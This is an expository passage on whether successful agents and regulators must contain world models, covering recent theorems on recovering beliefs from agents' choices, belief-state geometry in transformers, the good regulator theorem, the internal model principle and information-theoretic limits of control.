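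### Agents that toss coins or wear blindfolds

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent randomizes or sees only part of the world. Cifuentes (2026) studied both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two goals reveals nothing about the transition probability. It still succeeds half the time, whatever that probability is, and the best possible success rate is at most 1, so its regret on these goals never exceeds ½. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below ½. The estimate then comes from the highest r at which the robot is at least as likely to choose "more than r" as "at most r". The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, though the bound gets much worse as δ approaches ½.

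He also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomize. Suppose the robot must choose between reaching square 3 on each of its next k tries and missing it on the next try. The probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.109 and that of 22 is 0.098, while the probability of a miss is 0.1. An optimal robot therefore aims for the successes when k is 21 and for the miss when k is 22. These two choices alone show that the transition probability is between 0.897 and 0.901.

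His result for partial observation is stranger, because the experimenter can recover the figure of 0.9 from a robot that never knows where it is. If the robot is blindfolded, all the squares look alike to it. But if it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually have tried to go east from square 2 ten times, and each try still succeeds with probability 0.9. Since the goals have no deadline, the probabilities in the table and the best first move stay the same.

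This works only because the goals are defined by the real squares, and the robot can achieve such a goal without noticing. If the goals were defined only by what the robot observes, and all squares looked alike, the best policies would be the same for every set of transition probabilities, and the experimenter could learn nothing about those probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

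The blindfolded robot example shows that recovering a world model is not evidence of a belief state. The robot's first move depends on a fixed fact about the corridor. After that, it moves at random and doesn't need to remember anything about where it has been.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, look for a model of how the agent's observations will continue, which is closer to a belief. They assume that the experimenter can restart the episode to bring back the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. But in the tiger problem, the chance of hearing one exact sequence of sounds again falls exponentially with its length. They show that the experimenter can instead accept any history that leads to approximately the same belief, which adds a small, bounded error but reduces the number of samples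 exponentially. Their theorem requires the agent to be optimal on a rich class of goals, so it doesn't cover agents that make mistakes.

### Predictions as bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for mistakes, randomness and partial observation together. He turns each prediction into a bet. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. After some history, the agent bets on whether the actions will produce a result in that set. Someone then carries out the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The bet doesn't affect the world.

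In the tiger problem, one test is to listen once and hear a sound from the left. After a single sound from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and the test succeeds with probability 0.745. The margin, m, is the distance of this probability from ½, here 0.245. An agent that always bets on the likelier result wins with probability ½ + m. If it bets the wrong way with probability w, it wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best success rate that the agent loses, so its regret is

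δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the agent in the example bets the wrong way one time in ten, it wins with probability 0.696 instead of 0.745. That is a regret of 0.066.

The fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) rises with the margin, so mistakes on clear-cut tests cost more than mistakes on close ones. For all tests with a margin of at least g, regret is at least w × c, where

c = 4g / (1 + 2g).

Low regret therefore limits how often the agent makes the wrong bet when the answer is clear. If its average regret is 0.02 and half the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, it makes the wrong bet on those tests at most 6% of the time on average.

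If nearly every test had the same correct answer, an agent that always gave that answer would have low regret without predicting anything, just as a constant regulator can satisfy the 1970 theorem. Nayebi therefore requires the agent to face a fair number of clear-cut tests for each of the two answers.

For fully observed worlds, the same method replaces Richens and colleagues' limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. The resulting bound is weaker in that it includes the average regret divided by c, which deeper goals don't reduce. This term is 0.03 when g = 0.25 and the average regret is 0.02.

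### The cost of forgetting a distinction

The bets also show what an agent must remember. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last sound it heard. The next sound will come from the left with probability 0.846 after "left, left, left", but only 0.255 after "right, right, left". Both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, which is called aliasing, so it must bet on "left" with the same probability q after each. It therefore bets on the less likely side with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which averages to ½ for any q.

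Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this. Draw two histories at random, from pairs that end with the same observation, and draw a test at random. The aliasing mass is the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories although the test succeeds with probability at least ½ + g after one and at most ½ − g after the other. In every such case the agent makes the wrong bet half the time on average, and each wrong bet costs at least c. Hence

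average regret ≥ aliasing mass × c/2.

The two histories have to end with the same observation because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by looking, without remembering anything.

For example, let the margin be 0.25 and the aliasing mass 0.3. Then

c = (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 2/3,

and the regret is at least 0.3 × (2/3)/2 = 0.1. One can check this directly. Where the margins are exactly 0.25, an agent that remembered the difference would win 75% of its bets, while one that forgot it wins 50%. It loses a third of the best success rate in 30% of the cases, which is 0.1 overall. The theorem also works in the other direction, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 has an aliasing mass of at most 0.06.

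Unlike the exact theorems, this result is quantitative. The classical results on POMDPs show only that a belief state is sufficient, and Wentworth's theorem applies only to an agent that never errs or stores anything unnecessary. Nayebi's theorem allows the agent to err and to store any amount of unnecessary information, so it gives only a minimum for what memory must distinguish. For example, an agent that stores every sound it has ever heard also has no aliasing. If memory must also keep only the distinctions that the tests require, Nayebi shows that any two agents whose regret on the same tests shrinks to zero end up with the same memory, apart from the labels.

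Nayebi also applies the theorem to an agent whose circumstances switch between regimes. If two regimes look alike at the time but the same question has opposite answers in them, the agent's memory has to record which regime it is in. He compares this record to a basic function of emotion. The proof doesn't depend on the comparison, and a thermostat with summer and winter settings would also fit the description.

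### Why fair bets don't reveal probabilities

To choose the right side of a fair bet, an agent only needs to know whether a probability is above or below ½. In the tiger problem, if the agent has heard one more sound from the left than from the right, the next sound will come from the left with probability 0.745. If it has heard two more, the probability is 0.829, and "left" is still the right bet. An agent could win more by telling these histories apart if it faced bets on longer patterns of sounds, but no test separates them with a margin above 0.033, so an agent that forgets the difference loses little.

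In some worlds, an agent can bet optimally without knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose a coin under a cup shows heads with probability r, where r is more than ½. The agent's first action lifts the cup, and the coin never changes afterwards, so the future is either heads at every step or tails at every step. The agent should bet on any test that succeeds when the coin shows heads, and against any other test. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so nobody could learn r from the agent's bets, even if all of them were optimal. Nayebi uses a world of this kind to prove that fair bets don't determine an agent's predictions in general.

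Using several thresholds, as in the barometer example, solves this problem. We offer the agent a choice between a ticket on the test's success and each of several lotteries. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the ticket for heads to six of them if r is 0.6, and to nine of them if r is 0.9. The fraction of lotteries it turns down is an estimate of r.

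With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

The first term comes from the agent's wrong choices. To shift the estimate by e, the agent has to choose wrongly on the lotteries within e of the true probability. These mistakes reduce the winning probability by between 0 and e, or e/2 on average, and they make up a fraction e of all the choices, so the total reduction is about e²/2. The second term comes from the gaps between the lotteries.

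This makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, but a regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15. The agent can be imprecise about its probabilities because confusing 0.6 with 0.55 rarely changes a choice, and lowers performance only slightly when it does. To keep regret low, remembering large differences in probability matters much more than remembering small ones.

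### Belief states in trained networks

A theorem can show which distinctions a memory must keep, but not how a particular system keeps them. To find out how, researchers have studied neural networks trained to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these models, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step.

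*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues, studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks were trained on sequences of symbols generated by processes with hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, for all inputs and found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the fractal. The network had been trained only to predict the next symbol and had received no information about the hidden states.

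One reason to expect such a match is that, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief. Two contexts that lead to nearby beliefs must therefore lead to similar predictions about everything that follows.

Two papers from 2025 followed up on this finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* describes how attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions, builds the geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* reports the same kind of geometry in transformers and in three types of recurrent network. It covers Mess3 and three other processes whose most compact summary requires the mathematics of quantum theory, or something more general,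 rather than a list of probabilities for ordinary hidden states. The networks' activations matched the compact summary, which suggests that networks learn whatever compact summary predicts the future, and that the posterior over hidden states is only one example.

All these networks had trained on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six pretrained language models, with no further training, long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Using positions after the first 15,000, they fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct beliefs and tested it on held-out positions. At the best layer, the activations accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the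 beliefs. When they shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones, the fit almost disappeared.

These results also show a weakness of Mess3 as a test case. Its next-symbol probabilities determine the belief by a linear formula, so a linear regression can't distinguish a network that tracks the belief from one that only predicts the next symbol. In the other 30 processes, the belief contains information beyond the next-symbol probabilities, and Balcells and colleagues found this extra information in the activations.

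Next they altered the part of the activations where the regression had found the belief. Two kinds of targeted change left the predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models therefore appear to use this information to make predictions.

The evidence has limits. Balcells and colleagues picked processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the results don't show how often models track beliefs in general. The main model's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a rule based on the last three to five letters, even though its activations contained more information. On several processes, the smallest model did no better than a rule based on only the last letter. Strings made from only two or three distinct letters are also very unlike ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026)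 objects that evidence from purely synthetic sequences doesn't show that transformers track beliefs in natural text, and proposes to test this by hiding a variable with eight states in natural-looking text.

### Is a model that an observer can recover inside the agent?

Suppose the robot in the corridor is just an enormous table that lists a first move for every goal. An experimenter can look up the goals one by one, find where the move changes and calculate the probability of 0.9. But the table doesn't contain that number, and the robot never calculates with it. One could say that the experimenter built the model, using the robot only as a source of data.

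Richens and colleagues concede part of this. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They point out that a network's policy is a function of its activations, so the activations must also contain the information. That is correct, but only in a weak sense of "contain". A shop that marks its prices in two currencies encodes an exchange rate in the same way, even if no one in the shop knows the rate.

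An observer also can't recover everything about the world. Nayebi describes two worlds where each of two actions leads to a certain state with probability ½. In the first, a hidden coin toss decides the result whatever the agent does. In the second, the two actions have opposite results for the same toss. If an agent reaches the state, the other action would also have led there in the first world, but not in the second. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities, so even a perfect estimate of them can't show what the other action would have done.

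The memory theorem's conclusion is more secure because it concerns the agent's state at the moment of a single bet, not what an observer could work out by combining the agent's answers to thousands of questions. If the agent is in the same state after hearing "left, left, left" as after "right, right, left", it can't bet differently in the two cases. An agent with low regret on bets that require this must therefore have some physical difference that depends on what it heard earlier, and an experimenter can look for that difference.

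But the difference doesn't have to look like a prediction. For fair bets on the next sound, the agent could use a peg that records which side is ahead. Anyone who, like Thobani, requires a model to make predictions that guide action would want to know how the agent uses the peg. The theorem doesn't show this, but experiments like those of Balcells and colleagues can, one system at a time.

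## Can any successful regulator be said to have a model?

Virgo and colleagues conclude that every good regulator has a model in their sense, but that the model may be trivial. Their theorem includes an observer, and they ask whether that observer could consistently treat the regulator as having beliefs, rather than looking for a model inside it. Even a robot that is only a lookup table lets an observer recover a model of its corridor. Virgo and colleagues had in mind a puzzle from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots. Researchers in that field have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which is hard to reconcile with the title of the 1970 paper.

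### Two coupled machines

The theorem describes an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps. The agent is a Moore machine, so its current state determines its action. The environment is a Mealy machine, which uses the action and its own current state to produce a new state and a sensor reading. The agent then moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the reading. Nothing is random, so the current states of the agent and environment determine their next states.

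One example is a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches off at a reading of 3 or more and on at a reading of 2 or less.

The observer chooses a good set, which contains the pairs of states that count as success. Suppose that 2 and 3 are the acceptable temperatures. Four pairs are then good, but not all of them lead to another good pair:

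| Present pair | Next pair | Is the next pair good? |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 2) | (off, 3) | Yes |
| (off, 3) | (on, 2) | Yes |
| (on, 3) | (off, 4) | No |
| (off, 2) | (on, 1) | No |

A set of pairs is forward-closed if a system that starts in it can never leave. A regulating set is a nonempty, forward-closed subset of the good set. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. For the thermostat, (on, 2) and (off, 3) form a regulating set.

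The good set contains pairs of agent and environment states, so it can restrict the agent's state instead of the environment's. An animal that regulates its body temperature therefore fits the definition, as does a thermostat that regulates a room. In both cases, the theorem's model is a model of the environment.

### From states to beliefs

For each agent state x, let B(x) be the set of environment states that accompany x in the regulating set. For the thermostat, B(on) contains only 2 and B(off) contains only 3. The observer reads "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2, and "off" as the belief that it is 3.

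These beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and gets reading s. The states that are still possible are

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : for some y in B, action a leads from y to y′ and produces reading s}.

This is a version of belief updating in which states are either possible or impossible and have no probabilities. The reasoner may also forget, by adopting a larger set that contains this one. A belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and every reading s,

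update(B(x), a, s) ⊆ B(x′),

where a is the action the agent takes in x, x′ is its next state, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

When the thermostat is on, the belief is that the temperature is 2, so heating should bring it to 3 and produce a reading of 3. The thermostat then switches off, and B(off) is 3, which matches. A reading of 7 would be impossible under the belief, so the updated set would be empty and the condition would allow any belief afterwards.

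The thermostat forgets nothing in this example, because its beliefs already predict each reading exactly. Suppose instead that every temperature from 1 to 4 is acceptable. The largest regulating set now has six pairs and gives much vaguer beliefs:

| Acceptable temperatures | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |

If the thermostat is on and then reads 3, a perfect reasoner would know that the temperature is 3. But the thermostat switches off, and "off" stands for 2, 3 or 4. Because it has only two states, an observer can attribute at most two different beliefs to it under any one interpretation. Likewise, an observer can attribute at most n different beliefs to a machine with n states, however many sets of environment states there are.

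### Why regulating and believing are equivalent

The main step of the proof is the lemma that a set of pairs is forward-closed exactly when its belief map B is consistent. To prove it, take any agent state x and any environment state y in B(x). The agent's action moves the environment from y to some new state y′ and produces a reading s, which moves the agent to x′. The set is forward-closed if the new pair (x′, y′) always belongs to it, that is, if y′ is always in B(x′).

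The new environment states that come from members of B(x) and produce the reading s make up the set update(B(x), a, s). They all lie in B(x′) exactly when this set is a subset of B(x′), which is the consistency condition. Every step works in both directions, so the lemma follows.

The definition must permit forgetting because forward closure ensures that B(x′) contains every state that is still possible, but B(x′) may also contain others. If the definition required an exact update, the thermostat with the wider range would fail it.

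Goals can be represented by N(x), the set of environment states that are good when the agent is in state x. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator if it has a consistent belief map, B(x) is non-empty for at least one x, and B(x) ⊆ N(x) for every x. On this reading, the agent always believes that its goal is being met. The last two conditions correspond to the regulating set being non-empty and contained in the good set. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as a subjective good regulator whose model is the environment itself.

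Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result applies to every good regulator and does not require the agent to see the whole environment. It avoids the objection about "unnecessarily complex" regulators because it is not about which regulator is simplest.

### The doorstop

A doorstop holds a door open by being there. In the theorem's terms, it has one state, one action and one possible reading. Its environment, the door and whatever pushes on it, may be complicated. The regulating set contains the conditions under which the door stays open permanently, and the doorstop's single belief is that one of these conditions holds. This belief never changes, because every condition in the set leads to another in the set.

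Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and do not recommend taking it seriously. The attributed model may describe the door and the wind in great detail, but none of the detail depends on the state of the doorstop. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change after looking for clues, speaking to witnesses and ruling out suspects, so the attributed model tracks real knowledge. They expect many systems to lie between the two, but do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from being a doorstop.

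The theorem also makes beliefs easy to attribute to an agent, because its weak definition of success requires only one starting point from which the agent never fails. Suppose the environment's state includes a list of every skid that a car will ever have. A driver who always turns left is then a good regulator, because on one possible list every skid goes left. An observer can interpret the driver as believing that this list is the true one. On an ordinary road he spins the car half the time, but failures from other starting points don't affect whether he meets the definition.

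If we leave out the goal, every agent has a consistent belief map in every environment, because the set of all pairs is always forward-closed. This set gives the belief that anything could be the case.

### Whose model is it?

The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, which outcomes are good, and which regulating set to use. Even if temperatures from 1 to 4 are allowed, an observer could keep the smaller regulating set and say that "on" means exactly 2, since the same thermostat is consistent with either interpretation.

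The observer can also choose a model that differs from the real environment, because consistency depends only on the agent and the attributed model. If someone disconnects the thermostat from its heater, the old interpretation remains consistent, although the beliefs it attributes to the thermostat are now wrong.

The approach comes from work on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The machine's workings rule out most interpretations. Virgo and colleagues therefore regard the patterns that permit an interpretation as real, and the beliefs as belonging to the observer as much as to the agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets a system's outward behaviour without referring to its internal states. A question about memory requires the internal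 states, because they limit how many beliefs a machine can have.

### Adding probabilities

Sets of possibilities are a poor description of an agent that learns from noisy evidence. In the tiger problem, either sound can occur wherever the tiger is, so no number of sounds rules out a side, and the belief would always be "left or right". Opening a door once one side leads by two sounds also fails about 3% of the time, so this rule can't guarantee success. Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic machines and say extending it to random ones is not obvious.

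An earlier definition does use probabilities. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign each state of a machine a probability distribution over hidden states, and call this assignment an interpretation map. When the machine moves to a new state after a reading, the distribution assigned to that state must be the exact Bayesian posterior. The machine's action must also be optimal for the distribution assigned to its current state. If both conditions hold, the machine can be interpreted as solving the POMDP. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes them.

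The peg board for the tiger problem meets this definition. Each sound moves the peg to the hole for the correct posterior, opening a door returns the peg to the middle, and the rule for opening doors is optimal at the beliefs the five holes stand for. A doorstop could qualify only in a POMDP where its one action was always optimal and the one belief it stood for never needed to change.

This definition is stricter because it doesn't allow forgetting. If the tiger sometimes switches doors between sounds, the middle hole has to stand for one probability after "left, right" and another after "right, left". Each hole can have only one distribution, so the interpretation fails, even though the peg board might still perform quite well. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition excludes approximate inference. Their own example is a machine whose state can be any number from 0 to 1 and whose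 action changes at 0.1188. It has as many states as there are beliefs, which is more than any finite machine can have.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Thobani criticized with his bicycle and rock examples, is control theory's counterpart of the good regulator theorem. Informally, the principle is that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track or counteract. Wonham and Francis (1976) gave the classic version for linear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*, and Wonham (1976) extended the idea to abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*.

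The best-known example is part of the PID controller. Suppose that a room loses 6 units of heat per minute on a cold day. A heater that supplies 2 units for each degree below the target settles 3 degrees too low, because that is where it supplies 6 units. Doubling the heater's response halves the shortfall but can't remove it. A PID controller also keeps a running total of past errors and adds heat in proportion to it. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it accounts for all 6 units. If the room loses 8 units per minute on another day, the total settles at a level that supplies 8.

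Once the room is at its target, the total stays constant, like the heat loss. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives this running total, the integrator, as a familiar example of an internal model. Kennaway found no sign of a model in the manual of his temperature controller, but by this standard the integrator is a model, though only of a constant. If the heat loss grows by 1 unit every minute, the total has to keep growing too, which requires a lasting error. To remove that error, the controller needs a second running total that models steady growth.

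Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind the abstract version. The controller acts on a plant, such as a room, which is also affected by an outside world that the controller can't influence. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach the target states and stay there. Once it has, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state, not on what it senses. These assumptions imply that the controller is a simplified copy of the whole settled system, in Ashby's sense of a homomorphism.

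The thermostat meets the last of these assumptions once it has settled into the cycle between 2 and 3 degrees. "On" and "off" then always alternate, so the readings make no difference. But if draughts keep changing the temperature within an acceptable range, the thermostat has to keep responding to them and the assumption fails. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many control strategies violate it for this reason.

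To show that the controller models the outside world alone, the traditional proof must also assume that each state of the outside world occurs with exactly one state of the whole settled system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify. The thermostat violates it in steady weather, because the weather has one state while the room and thermostat alternate between two.

They also translate the principle's models into beliefs. The belief for each controller state is the set of system states that the copy merges into it. These beliefs update consistently, but in a very restricted way, because readings never affect them and no two of them overlap. Neither restriction applies to the thermostat with the wider range, whose beliefs share temperatures 2 and 3 and whose next state depends on the reading.

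A commenter under *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation* complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The author agreed that this was about right, but said the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. The complaint is fair for the version of the theorem that assumes the controller ignores its surroundings once it has succeeded. Wonham's second version requires regulation to stay perfect when the system's parameters change. If those changes are varied enough, he can derive the controller's independence from its surroundings instead of assuming it.

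### Does a theorem about doorstops help a designer?

According to Virgo and colleagues, Conant and Ashby concluded that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues argue that this conclusion doesn't follow from their own theorem, because an engineer can make a doorstop, which the theorem covers, without thinking about models.

The attributed beliefs also don't always distinguish a good design from a poor one. If temperatures from 1 to 4 are allowed, a timer that has no sensor and turns the heater on and off at alternate steps has the same largest regulating set and the same attributed beliefs as the thermostat. But in a room that starts at 10 degrees, the thermostat brings the temperature down to the 2–3 cycle, while the timer keeps it near 10 forever. The internal model principle does distinguish them, because it requires the system to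 reach its target from any starting point.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* considers whether that principle is a selection theorem, a result that lets us infer something about a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for. Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets us infer very little about a system's structure, because the beliefs are the regulating set written in another form, and anything that follows from them already follows from that set.

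The new form can still help a designer find mistakes. Suppose the detective has three suspects, A, B and C, one of whom is guilty, and receives two clues in turn, each clearing a different innocent suspect. If the detective's memory were in the same state after "A is innocent" as after "B is innocent", the belief for that state would have to include all three suspects, since B or C could be guilty in the first case and A or C in the second. If the next clue then cleared C, both A and B would remain possible, and the detective could be wrong whichever one they named. A detective who must always be right therefore needs a separate memory state for each of the three possible first clues.

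## How many responses and how much information does regulation take?

A regulator that acts at once and has nothing to remember still faces a limit like the detective's, because it can cope with varied disturbances only if it has varied responses. Ashby worked out this limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 14 years before the good regulator theorem, and called it the law of requisite variety. He used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which measures variety in bits.

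### The law of requisite variety

Suppose a tray on a turntable can stop at eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 around the circle. It starts at 0, and a disturbance turns it forward by 0 to 7 positions, all equally likely. The regulator sees where the tray has stopped and can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 positions. The outcome is the final position.

The regulator can return the tray to 0 from positions 0 to 3 and bring it to 4 from positions 4 to 7. The tray then ends at 0 half the time and at 4 half the time, so the outcome entropy is 1 bit. No policy can lower the entropy further, because each response brings the tray to a given final position from only one starting position. Four responses can therefore bring it there from at most four of the eight starting positions, so no final position can have a probability above ½, and a distribution with no probability above ½ has an entropy of at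 least 1 bit.

The argument needs one condition: for a fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. The law then states that

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Here H(D) is 3 bits, and four responses have an entropy of at most 2 bits, which leaves at least 1.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(D;R) = Σ p(d, r) log₂ [p(d, r) / (p(d) p(r))] = H(D) − H(D|R).

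The sum runs over all pairs of a disturbance and a response, and H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so it equals H(R) − H(R|D) and can't exceed H(R).

Once we know the response, the condition lets us work out the disturbance from the outcome, and the outcome from the disturbance. The two are then equally uncertain, so H(Z|R) = H(D|R). Knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average, so

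H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The bound with I(D;R) is more informative. A regulator that picks one of its four turns at random has a response entropy of 2 bits, but its responses carry no information about the disturbance, so all 3 bits of outcome entropy remain.

Conant's 1969 work was about this flow of information from disturbance to regulator. The same inequality explains his result that error control can never bring the outcome entropy to zero. A perfect error-controlled regulator would receive no information, so I(D;R) would be 0 and H(Z) would have to be at least H(D).

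A regulator can have enough responses and still fail if they aren't the right ones. If it can turn the tray back by 0, 1, 3 or 4 positions, it still has four responses, but no two final positions are enough to cover all eight disturbances. At best, it leaves the tray at one position half the time, at a second three-eighths of the time and at a third one-eighth of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.41 bits.

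### Systems that absorb disturbances

If a spring pulls the tray back to 0 after every turn, the outcome entropy is 0 instead of 3 bits, even when the regulator does nothing and H(R) is 0. The law doesn't apply because all eight disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response. In the same way, a fixed putter was perfect on the golfer's slope because the slope brought every ball to the hole.

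Many systems absorb only part of the disturbance. Replace the spring with notches, so that from every odd position the tray slips back to the even position before it. A regulator that can turn it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 positions now always gets it to 0, with only four responses. In general, if at most k disturbances share an outcome under any one response, then the response and outcome together leave at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty about the disturbance. The bound becomes

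H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − log₂ k,

which for the notched tray is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

### What a bit of sensing is worth

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a bound that covers systems of both kinds. They compared closed-loop control, in which the response may depend on the system's state, with open-loop control, in which it may not. Let S be the state before the regulator acts and Z the state afterwards. The regulator removes ΔH = H(S) − H(Z) bits of entropy, and their theorem is that

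ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(S;R),

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that any open-loop regulator could remove with the same set of responses, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a proof that takes three steps. First, look only at the occasions when the regulator makes a particular response r. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop regulator would do if it always made response r and the state had the distribution p(s|r). It therefore removes at most ΔH_open, and averaging over all the responses gives

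H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ ΔH_open.

Next, H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), so the inequality still holds when we replace H(Z|R) with H(Z). We then add the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|R), to both sides.

For the plain turntable, ΔH_open is 0, because any fixed turn only renumbers the positions. The theorem then reduces to H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R), the inequality behind Ashby's law. With the spring, ΔH_open is 3 bits and the regulator needs no information.

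The theorem is false without the phrase "from any starting distribution". Suppose a regulator has to turn the tray back by exactly the right amount, and any mistake sends it to one of the positions 1 to 7 at random. The tray starts at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A regulator that sees the starting position gets 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. One that always assumes the tray is at 1 is wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 2.40. If ΔH_open were this second regulator's −1.40 bits, the theorem would require 1 ≤ −1.40 + 1, which is false. ΔH_open is instead the best open-loop result from any starting distribution. That is 0, reached when the tray's position is already certain, and 1 ≤ 0 + 1 is true.

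### Flipping a bit

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a one-bit system. The regulator flips the bit when its sensor reads 1 and leaves it alone when the sensor reads 0. Without a sensor, neither flipping the bit nor leaving it alone can reduce its entropy, so ΔH_open is 0.

Suppose the bit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. With a perfect sensor, it always ends at 0, so the regulator has gained 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends at 0 with probability 0.9, which leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits. The regulator has removed 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is also the mutual information. The driver who senses the direction of a skid correctly nine times out of ten has the same problem and the same remaining entropy. A sensor that is always wrong lets the regulator remove as much entropy as a perfect one does, because the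 bit then always ends at 1.

A regulator can also waste information. Suppose the bit starts at 1 only 20% of the time and the sensor is still wrong 10% of the time. The regulator lowers the bit's entropy from 0.722 bits to 0.469, a reduction of 0.253, but the mutual information between the sensor reading and the bit's starting value is 0.358 bits. The other 0.105 bits go unused, so someone who knows the reading can still predict the bit better after the regulator has acted than someone who doesn't. The bit is then wrong with probability 0.027 if the sensor read 0, and 0.308 if it read 1.

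Sometimes a better rule recovers the loss. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and both are normally distributed. The mutual information between the temperature and the reading is 1.16 bits. A regulator that corrects for the full measured deviation removes only 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature, because it adds the thermometer's error to the room. Touchette and Lloyd show that it should correct for a fixed fraction of the measured deviation, here 80%, which removes all 1.16 bits. This correction equals the posterior mean of the room's deviation, so in this case the regulator makes the best use of the information by acting on its belief about the deviation.

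In chaotic systems, small differences grow, and every available action may increase the entropy. If each action doubles the range in which the state might lie, ΔH_open is −1 bit. The regulator then has to gather at least 1 bit at every step to keep the uncertainty from growing, for example by sensing which half of the range the state is in.

### Inferring information from results

The theorem lets an observer work out the least information a regulator's responses must carry, without examining the regulator. If the plain tray starts at any of eight positions and ends at one of two, the regulator has removed 2 bits of uncertainty about its position. No fixed turn could have removed any, so the regulator's responses must carry at least 2 bits of information about where the tray started. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one applies to regulators far from optimal.

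The inferred amount of information can be much too low. For example, a regulator of the tray that scatters after a mistake might be able to tell only which pair of positions the tray is in (0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 6 and 7), and always assume the even one. If all eight positions are equally likely, it is right half the time and removes 0.60 bits of entropy, although its responses carry 2 bits of information. An observer could get a better estimate by starting the tray only at even positions. The regulator then always succeeds and removes 2 bits, so the bound gives the correct figure.

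A single open-loop action can make the bound useless. If the one-bit system also has a reset button that sets the bit to 0, ΔH_open is 1 bit, which is the most any regulator can remove. An observer then can't infer from a regulator's success that it used any information, even if the regulator never presses the button and relies entirely on its sensor.

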